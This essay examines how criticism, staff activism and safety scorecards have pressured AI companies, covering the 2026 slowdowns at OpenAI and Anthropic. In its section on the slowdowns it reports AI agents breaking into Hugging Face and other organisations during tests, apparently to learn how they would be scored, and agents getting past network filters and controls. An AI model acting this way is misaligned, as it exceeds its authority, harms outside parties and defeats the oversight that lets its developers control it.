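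After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would have. Most of the benefit he measured therefore came from employers who had not been named but did not want to be next. Anthropic's admission about its own contracts, two months after the OpenAI scandal, looks like an example of the same effect.

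Shaming should work less well on AI companies than on these workplaces. A government agency had inspected the workplaces and proved the violations, and every employer knew roughly what would lead to a press release. Critics of AI companies often have to argue from leaks, and they disagree about what counts as an offence. The employers may also have feared a fine as much as the publicity, because a press release about a nearby workplace reminded them that inspectors were active. The violations also had known remedies, such as guard rails, whereas the remedy for dangerous capability research may be to stop doing it, which costs far more.

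### How criticism can backfire

The most common complaint about these successes is that companies concede only what is easy for them to give up. Research on boycotts partly supports this. Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King (2013), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and found that the targeted companies publicised more of their good works, especially when the boycott attracted heavy press coverage. A company that can satisfy its critics with statements has less reason to change anything else. But some easy concessions can help critics win harder ones. Former staff who are released from a promise of silence, for example, can reveal information that supports a larger demand, which a new slogan doesn't do. Critics who have to choose should therefore ask first for concessions that give them more information about the company.

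Critics also tend to be hardest on the companies that have promised most. Calvin told reporters that the draft bill made him "viscerally angry", but he had no comparable reason to be angry at companies that had circulated no bill. This can discourage companies from making promises. Suppose that a safety pledge earns a company 2 units of benefit in goodwill, and breaking it brings criticism that does 5 units of harm. The pledge is then worth making only if the chance of having to break it is below 40%. If critics become three times as harsh, that limit falls to about 13%. Harsher criticism also makes a company more likely to keep a pledge it has already made, so the net effect depends on whether critics most need companies to make new promises or to keep old ones.

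The better remedy is to press silent companies too, by asking every company the same questions, as published scorecards try to do. Amodei doesn't ask for gentler treatment, and told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day. But conceding may not reduce the criticism much. When Amodei announced his outline and the six-week delay, Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

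A more serious danger is that criticised companies will disclose less. Mowshowitz observes that the risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain embarrassing and alarming facts. If critics use those facts mainly against the companies that published them, the next reports will probably reveal less. Leaks carry a similar risk. Outsiders could attack the draft bill only because someone gave it to Politico, and Anthropic now has a reason to show its next draft to fewer people. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, Wiblin cited Wall Street Journal reporting that traced the dismissals to a leak investigation.

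Legal duties to disclose partly solve this problem, because a company can't withdraw a report that the law requires. But a company can still give regulators one document and run itself by another, as Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance shows. Critics can help by treating a fault more leniently when the company reports it candidly than when somebody else uncovers it, but they rarely coordinate well enough to do so.

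Criticism may also harden opposition to safety measures. Warnings that AI could end in disaster have antagonized people in government. In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on why fear of AI is appropriate, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Amodei answered with a public statement, which 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes as a promise that Anthropic's models have no political bias and that it remains committed to American leadership in AI. Opponents of regulation can therefore use public criticism to obtain reassurances too. In 2026, when Anthropic was being criticized for the weakness of its draft bill, Sacks complained that the bill's definition of a frontier system was so broad that it would hurt startups, according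 to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

If campaigners warn of catastrophe for years and none occurs, officials may stop listening just as the danger becomes real.

Safety campaigners are not to blame for all of this hostility. Sacks and many investors had commercial and political reasons to oppose regulation, and campaigners could not have won them over by speaking more softly. Opposition also did not grow steadily. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into influencing the 2026 midterm elections on AI. Campaigners can avoid raising false alarms by making claims that people can check within months, about a missing report or a contract clause, and by admitting how uncertain the larger danger is. The criticism of OpenAI's exit agreements succeeded in less than a week, and people could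 agree with it without believing that AI might destroy the world.

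## Pressure from staff and colleagues, and the slowdowns of 2026

A researcher can ignore a stranger who calls the work reckless more easily than a colleague who does, because colleagues decide whom to hire, whom to write papers with and whose results to admire. Colleagues can also single out one person. If a researcher's old supervisor refuses to join the next project, the researcher can't think that the blame belongs to somebody else, as each of the hundreds of people who worked on a model can when a newspaper attacks their company for training something dangerous.

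But colleagues usually discourage caution. AI researchers earn esteem mainly by making models more capable and by doing it first, so one who delays a result to test it may lose the credit to a rival. Peer pressure for caution therefore has to change what researchers admire, or at least get them to treat some work as unacceptable.

### Two campaigns of 2018

AI researchers managed to single out such work twice in the spring of 2018, and both cases involved weapons. That February KAIST, a leading technical university in South Korea, had opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms manufacturer. On 4 April Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, released a letter in which more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries promised to boycott the whole university. They would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or collaborate on its research until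 its president ruled out autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, did so almost at once, and the signatories called off the boycott within days, though the centre stayed open. Shin said KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, so his promise may have changed very little.

The protest at Google took longer. Google was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. By early April, according to the New York Times, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw. About 4,000 eventually signed, and around a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

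Google's staff clearly changed Google, but they had much less effect on Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. This is a nearly pure case of displacement. Google also dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed six years of activism by AI researchers. He concluded that its success so far had depended on a coherent shared culture and on the bargaining power of researchers, whom employers badly needed and could not easily replace. His explanation drew on research into how employees organise and bargain, and into epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who share beliefs and values and whose knowledge gives them influence over policy.

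Both conditions are harder to meet when the target is capability research. Many AI researchers dislike autonomous weapons and can refuse to build them without giving up their careers. They agree far less about whether making models more capable is wrong, and many would have to give up their careers to refuse that work. Their bargaining power may also shrink. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If AI systems do more of the research, a walkout by humans will stop less of it, although the few people who still direct the work may become even harder to replace.

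Staff do not always use their bargaining power to promote caution. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. He was chief executive again within a week. This was the largest use of staff power at an AI company so far, and the employees used it to overrule a board whose legal duty was to OpenAI's charitable mission.

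### Whether persuasion could slow AI

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared AI had given up on persuasion without really trying it. She wrote that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time by ordinary means, without something close to the world government that these people assumed was necessary. Her examples include nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and a strep A vaccine that American regulators kept out of human trials for decades. In the 1970s, biologists also briefly suspended some of their own recombinant DNA experiments.

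Her methods were similarly ordinary. People could decline to work on AI, ask researchers and funders to do the same, reproach those who refused, and organise the researchers who already thought their own work might kill everyone. Quite a few researchers thought this. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, 48% of the machine-learning researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. She also rejected the complaint that such campaigning would betray AI researchers. She thought that people who openly argue for what they want aren't breaking any agreement, though they may still suffer for it.

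Most of Grace's examples are narrower than AI, and law or consumer distaste influenced them more than colleagues' opinions did. They therefore don't rebut Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection to permanent abandonment, but she was mainly arguing for delay.

Researchers may believe in the danger and hurry anyway, which is a harder problem. Grace answered that an AI race need not reward the winner, since a company or country that wins by building something uncontrollable loses along with everybody else. How strongly this argument favors holding back depends on what the racers think of each other. Suppose a company values winning safely at 10 and a catastrophe at 0. If it races a rival, each is equally likely to win and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If it holds back, the rival wins, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 20% because the rival can hurry less. A company that values the rival's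 safe victory at 8 expects 6.3 from racing and 6.4 from holding back, so it does slightly better by holding back. If it values that victory at only 5, it expects 5.25 from racing and 4 from holding back, so it races.

The break-even value in this example is about 7.8. Persuading researchers that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough, because someone who dreads the rival will race even with the same estimate of the danger. Amodei reasoned this way in November 2026 when he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A campaigner who wants to slow a company like his may have to talk about China at least as much as about AI.

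### Speaking out, arguing inside or leaving

Researchers who want their company to slow down can say so publicly, argue for it privately or refuse to work there. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly". He had done capability research himself, having spent three years on pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

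Leaving gave Coxon an audience and made him easier to believe. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest, so he had no stake in Anthropic's valuation and nobody could say he was advertising its products. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners later. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic was behaving in 2026, but better evidence of what people who train its models fear.

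An old objection to leaving is that the most cautious people go first. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the members who care most about an organisation's quality leave, it loses the people most likely to complain. Suppose 90 of a company's 300 leading researchers are seriously worried. If 60 of them resign and only one in ten of their replacements shares the worry, the share who are worried falls from 30% to 12%. The worried researchers who remain will lose more arguments, and the company may be working at full speed again within months.

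How much this matters depends on what work the departing staff did. A safety researcher who resigns takes away knowledge of how to control the systems, while someone like Coxon takes away skill at making them more capable. If people like Coxon are hard to replace, their departure slows the company even though the remaining staff are less cautious. A public resignation may also deter some applicants. The numbers above would look better if Coxon's post had deterred many, but nobody has published a count.

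Amodei makes the fullest case for staying at such a company, and for founding one. He argues that when many groups can build powerful AI, the risk depends heavily on how they build it, so careful people should be among the builders, where they can set an example that rivals feel pressed to match. He admits that setting an example works best from the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe. Mowshowitz replies that a company in second place can also set an example, so setting an example doesn't justify racing for first, and that Amodei never explains how Anthropic would find out that safety was impossible. The same question applies to employees who stay because they expect to leave when things get bad enough. They should probably decide what would count as bad enough before they have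 more shares to lose.

Researchers who argue privately keep their jobs and access, but colleagues may not learn how many of them agree. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon wrote that senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If everyone does this, each worried researcher may think the others aren't worried. Speaking publicly while staying employed would correct that impression, but it carries some risk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn.

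Coxon urged those who remained to "call for different conditions" together. A joint demand partly solves the replacement problem, because a company can replace one researcher much more easily than fifty. It works best when the employer believes the researchers might leave, and those who have privately decided never to leave can rely only on the strength of their arguments.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the pacing essay

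The year 2026 is an unusually good test of this, because staff spoke out in large numbers and the two leading companies did slow some of their work. But other things happened at the same time. In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen login details and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored.

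Other companies reported similar accidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models. Google disclosed three in September, four months after they happened and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Also in July, staff of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which requested tools to slow AI research. It did not mention the break-in. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, and the request was addressed to the US government, so this was not an ordinary case of staff pressing their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something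 and also knows that everyone else knows it. People who worry privately may not know that others share their concern.

The signatories also asked for less than many readers supposed. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the back. Mowshowitz thinks that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, and only want to avoid the far greater speed that might follow once AI systems do the research.

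Coxon resigned next, and four days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents would do. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

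Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because companies would not have known what to do with the extra time. Studying the models of that period to learn about the dangers of later ones was, in his comparison, like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. By 2026 the models were capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

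1. Each company would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside it, with access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law might otherwise forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same and that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" there in recent weeks, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

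### What the companies held back

| Company and time | Work it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August | Safeguards that needed strengthening |
| Anthropic, August | Some cybersecurity tests and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Break-ins by Claude during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Agents that had got around its controls |
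| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A model that did not reliably stay within its authority |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model; general release of some advanced models; some internal use of one model | Security and alignment |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's August pauses. Reports differ on the cause of its September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence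 Control Question* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Both companies published statements on 30 November. In Anthropic's, Amodei said the company would extend the six-week delay of pretraining if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

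Amodei added an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances its abilities before using that model for research on making later ones more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before it helps to build the next. He wants the law to require every frontier company to wait longer, 60 to 90 days at first.

Altman and Brockman proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, but they did not announce a new pause. They said the first test should be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They suggested setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the next piece of text a geometric average probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI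 promised to publish its figures over time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News, so outsiders could not yet use it to compare companies.

### Why they slowed down

The break-ins best explain the earliest pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both acted within weeks of learning of them, and suspended the kinds of work that might cause more. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have paused work less useful to it than reinforcement learning. Official investigations may have added to the pressure. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission had begun examining the large AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

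Coxon can't have started the slowdown, because OpenAI had paused some training and begun discussing pacing before he resigned. Amodei doesn't list him among his reasons, and four days is a short time to draft a plan for a whole industry. Alberto suggests, more plausibly, that the resignation and the break-ins had made the public ready to take such an essay seriously. That would have made the essay easier to publish, even if Amodei had long meant to write it.

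The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that staff mattered, since KTVU attributes it to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. Those concerns rested on test results, so it is hard to separate the effect of staff pressure from that of the evidence of danger. But somebody still had to argue that the results justified shelving the model, and the same tests might have changed nothing at a company where nobody dared to make that argument.

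On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were deeply worried about their companies' unreleased models. Some thought they could fix the problems, while others wanted all training of new models to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some also thought executives had become "out of touch" with the risks. Amodei's announcement six days later can naturally be read as a concession to them.

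But Anthropic had decided on the delay at least a month earlier. In the public filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, it told investors that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. The Axios report therefore cannot have caused the original decision, though people inside the company may have been arguing about it long before the report.

The filing also points to another cause. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic explained the delay there as a way to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. A thief could remove the model's safeguards, so preventing theft protects the public. It also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset, so a company with no fear of superintelligent AI might have done the same. In November, Amodei gave alignment as a second purpose. Either the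 work had expanded by then, or he was emphasising what his new audience cared about.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares. This commercial interest is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's proposals for industry-wide limits, which could preserve its lead, but it explains the delay less well. Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase half of a three-month lead.

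Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is very weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced index funds to buy.

The break-ins probably caused the August pauses and contributed to OpenAI's September pause. Security is the best-documented cause of Anthropic's delay. Staff concerns probably mattered most when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The more alarmed employees wanted their companies to stop training new models, and none of the companies did. Coxon had suggested a milder measure, "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but did not get that either.

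### What continued

Anthropic delayed the training run but went on releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and announced two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay. If such research still advances at a third of the company's normal pace, a six-week delay costs about four weeks of progress. At twice the previous year's speed, a year with four lost weeks still contains 96 weeks of progress at the old rate. (METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so the true figure could be a good deal lower.)

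Anthropic still plans to have AI build better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the filing as making this the core of the business and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also understands the company to mean that it will admit evaluators on its own, but will otherwise pace itself only if the whole industry does. The November delay went somewhat further, since no rival had agreed to match it.

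The companies also slowed down at different times. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the same week that OpenAI announced its September pause, and Anthropic slowed down two months later. Each company therefore lost ground to the other during its own delay. If they had slowed down together, the same weeks of delay would have set both back less, because neither would have gained on the other. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards.

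Outsiders could not easily verify whether Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining. Tech Trenches observes that only the company knew the original date, and only the company will decide when the safety work is finished. The post's author still believes that Anthropic did move the date, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

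## Tracking and rating research groups

To judge whether a company has slowed down, people need a record of what it was doing before. Companies seldom share their records, so outsiders have made their own, ranging from lists of research projects to report cards on safety. These depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

### Counting the projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists the 45 active AGI projects Baum could find, across 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72, across 37 countries. It records each project's type of institution, country, size, stated goals, military connections and engagement with safety, and whether the project published its code. The information comes from scholarly papers, websites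 and press articles.

The count rose mainly because Fitzgerald and colleagues searched better. They added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and they followed up suggestions from readers. They found that 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the first survey had missed at least 25, more than a third. They treat even the 72 as a lower bound, because they searched mainly in English and only in open sources. Their search misses groups that publish nothing, which are the ones a worried outsider would most like to find.

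Most of the 72 projects did nothing visible about safety, and some openly dismissed it. Only nine had identifiable military connections. The surveys did not try to measure how close any project was to AGI. Their closest measure was project size, based on the number of staff, which was a poor guide. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based efforts to model the brain. DeepMind and OpenAI went on to lead the field, while both brain projects have since closed. Anthropic, founded in 2021 after both surveys, appears in neither.

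### Checking promises

Other trackers cover only large companies and compare what those companies promised with what they did. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero there means the company disclosed nothing that earned a point, so a company that kept excellent defences secret would score the same as one with no defences.

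Broken deadlines are easier to catch. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, could notice that xAI had missed its May 2025 deadline without an inside source, because it only had to keep track of the date.

Whoever runs a tracker has to keep updating it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, updated its ratings in July 2026, but Zach Stein-Perlman's two trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, had not been updated since September 2025. In the meantime, several companies had rewritten their promises. A tracker that checks companies only against their current promises will record an improvement when a company deletes a promise it was about to break, so trackers need to keep the old versions too.

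### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

Scorecards go further and turn such records into a grade. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year. The institute is an American nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine of them. A grade comes about in four steps:

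1. The institute chooses indicators. There were 37 this time, in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.
2. It collects evidence from company documents, research papers, press reports and outside tests, and sends each company a survey of 35 questions. Five of the nine answered.
3. Seven outside experts grade the companies from A+ to F in the domains they know. They grade against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies, and each decides how much weight an indicator deserves.
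4. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains.

Anthropic came first with a C+. Its domain grades were C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, which are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points on the American scale and average 2.55. Its published score is 2.66, presumably because each letter covers a range of scores. If four experts graded a domain and one of them had given Anthropic a full letter more, its overall score would have risen by 1/24, or about 0.04, to the 2.7 needed for a B−. A change of that size would also have kept OpenAI from falling from a C+ to a C, since its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short. The 0.65-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is far too wide for one expert to have caused.

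The domains count equally, so information sharing affects a company's overall grade as much as existential safety, which covers how the company plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A company without a good plan can therefore raise its overall grade by being open about other things. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and can't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights. The Index would therefore have had trouble judging the security work for which Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that the experts agreed or that some gave an A and others an F.

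Mistral, the French company that came last, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models. Its objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from training the safeguards out of a model, because it is very hard to stop them once they have the weights. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and both got more than twice Mistral's score.

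### What companies did afterwards

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D | D | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | F |

Most grades rose during the first year and then stopped rising. Changes to the institute's indicators and panel between editions may explain some of this. The institute's aims may also have shifted a little. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the first edition's purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum.

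The clearest response was to the survey. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part for the first time. By July 2026, Meta had joined them and xAI had stopped answering. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers are evidence for others, such as the quality of whistleblowing policies. Both companies' rankings may therefore have changed partly because the experts had more information about Meta and less about xAI, although Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework.

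Several companies published fuller frameworks that year, but legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and the United States, and the law is the likelier cause. The companies moved backwards on pausing, the most expensive commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped their commitments to pause.

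Even gains in openness can fade. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, largely because developers disclosed new information while Stanford was scoring them. In December 2025 the average was about 40. The fall is partly due to that edition's different indicators and its addition of several secretive companies, but it gives little reason to think the ratings made developers lastingly more open.

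### Whether ratings change conduct elsewhere

Rated AI companies are hard to compare with similar unrated ones because the Index covers most of the frontier. Environmental ratings allow a better test. In the early 2000s KLD, which rated American companies for socially minded investors, greatly expanded its list, giving many companies their first environmental rating. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel tracked the toxic emissions of several hundred companies, which American plants must report to the government. Companies with poor ratings later cut emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The effect was strongest where improvement was cheap and in industries that regulators already watched closely.

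The study is encouraging because it measured pollution itself rather than the next rating. But the same two scholars, with David Levine, had found in 2009 that KLD's list of environmental "strengths" did not predict later pollution, although companies with more "concerns" did pollute slightly more in later years. Scorecards for AI contain many strengths, such as having a policy or signing a code.

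Restaurant grades show how easily people overestimate a rating's effect. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that this cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, and the figure became standard evidence for such schemes. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data and found that an earlier salmonella outbreak in southern California explained the drop. Once they allowed for it, they found no sign that the grades had prevented illness.

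The KLD result probably applies to inexpensive AI safety measures, so poorly rated companies may well publish a policy or open a reporting channel. It is much weaker evidence that a rating would make a company delay a training run, which is expensive. AI research also has no measure equivalent to kilograms of toxic chemicals, so a study like Chatterji and Toffel's could not check whether the better-rated companies had become less dangerous. xAI, which had a poor grade in December 2025, did the opposite of what one would expect from Chatterji and Toffel's study.

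### How to raise a score without becoming safer

Accurate ratings can still do harm, as they did in the 1990s when New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from heart bypass operations. A surgeon can lower that rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, and found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients and that the sicker ones had fared worse.

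An AI company could do something similar with its tests for dangerous abilities. A model's test results depend on how hard the testers try, for instance by giving it tools or many attempts. A company that tries half-heartedly can truthfully report that it found no dangerous ability. The Index has an indicator for whether companies disclose these methods, which helps, but outsiders who read about the testing still can't repeat it.

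A company can raise its score more easily through paperwork than by changing its research. If xAI had answered the survey, published its models' instructions and signed the voluntary codes, and the experts had raised its information-sharing grade from D to B, it would have gained two points in one of six domains, or 0.33 overall. That would have taken it from 0.65, an F, to 0.98, a D−, without changing any of its experiments. Two of the ten indicators in that domain measure cooperation with the institute itself: whether a company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute had organised.

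A company can also have a policy and not follow it. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The experts noticed this because the Index has separate indicators for a company's policy and its record. Companies can't as easily satisfy indicators of their conduct just by writing a policy, so a scorecard meant to change research should give those indicators most of the weight.

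### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

Trackers could also publish how capable each group is, which readers would probably find more exciting than whistleblowing policies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which knowing groups' capabilities can make a disaster more likely.

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. When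 µ is small, teams differ little in capability, so a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting safety.

Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1. Each wants to maximise its safety level times its chance of winning.

Suppose first that neither team knows even its own capability. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that drops its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 55%, but its expected payoff falls to about 0.9 × 0.55, slightly less than 0.5, so neither team cuts safety and there is no disaster.

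If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team realises it will probably lose unless it takes risks. As long as its rival reasons the same way, its chance of winning is proportional to its score, so it maximises s(x − s), where s is its safety and x its capability, by choosing s = x/2. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and disaster follows one time in three.

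Now let both teams know both capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it will cut its safety almost to zero if that would let it win. The leader can stay ahead only if it keeps its own safety at or below Δ. With a lead of 0.2 it accepts an 80% chance of disaster, although it is the better team and would have won safely if neither had known anything. (At lower enmity the weaker team has something to lose, and the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1.)

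| What each team knows | Risk when capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3 | Risk when they are 1.5 and 0.3 | Average risk over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

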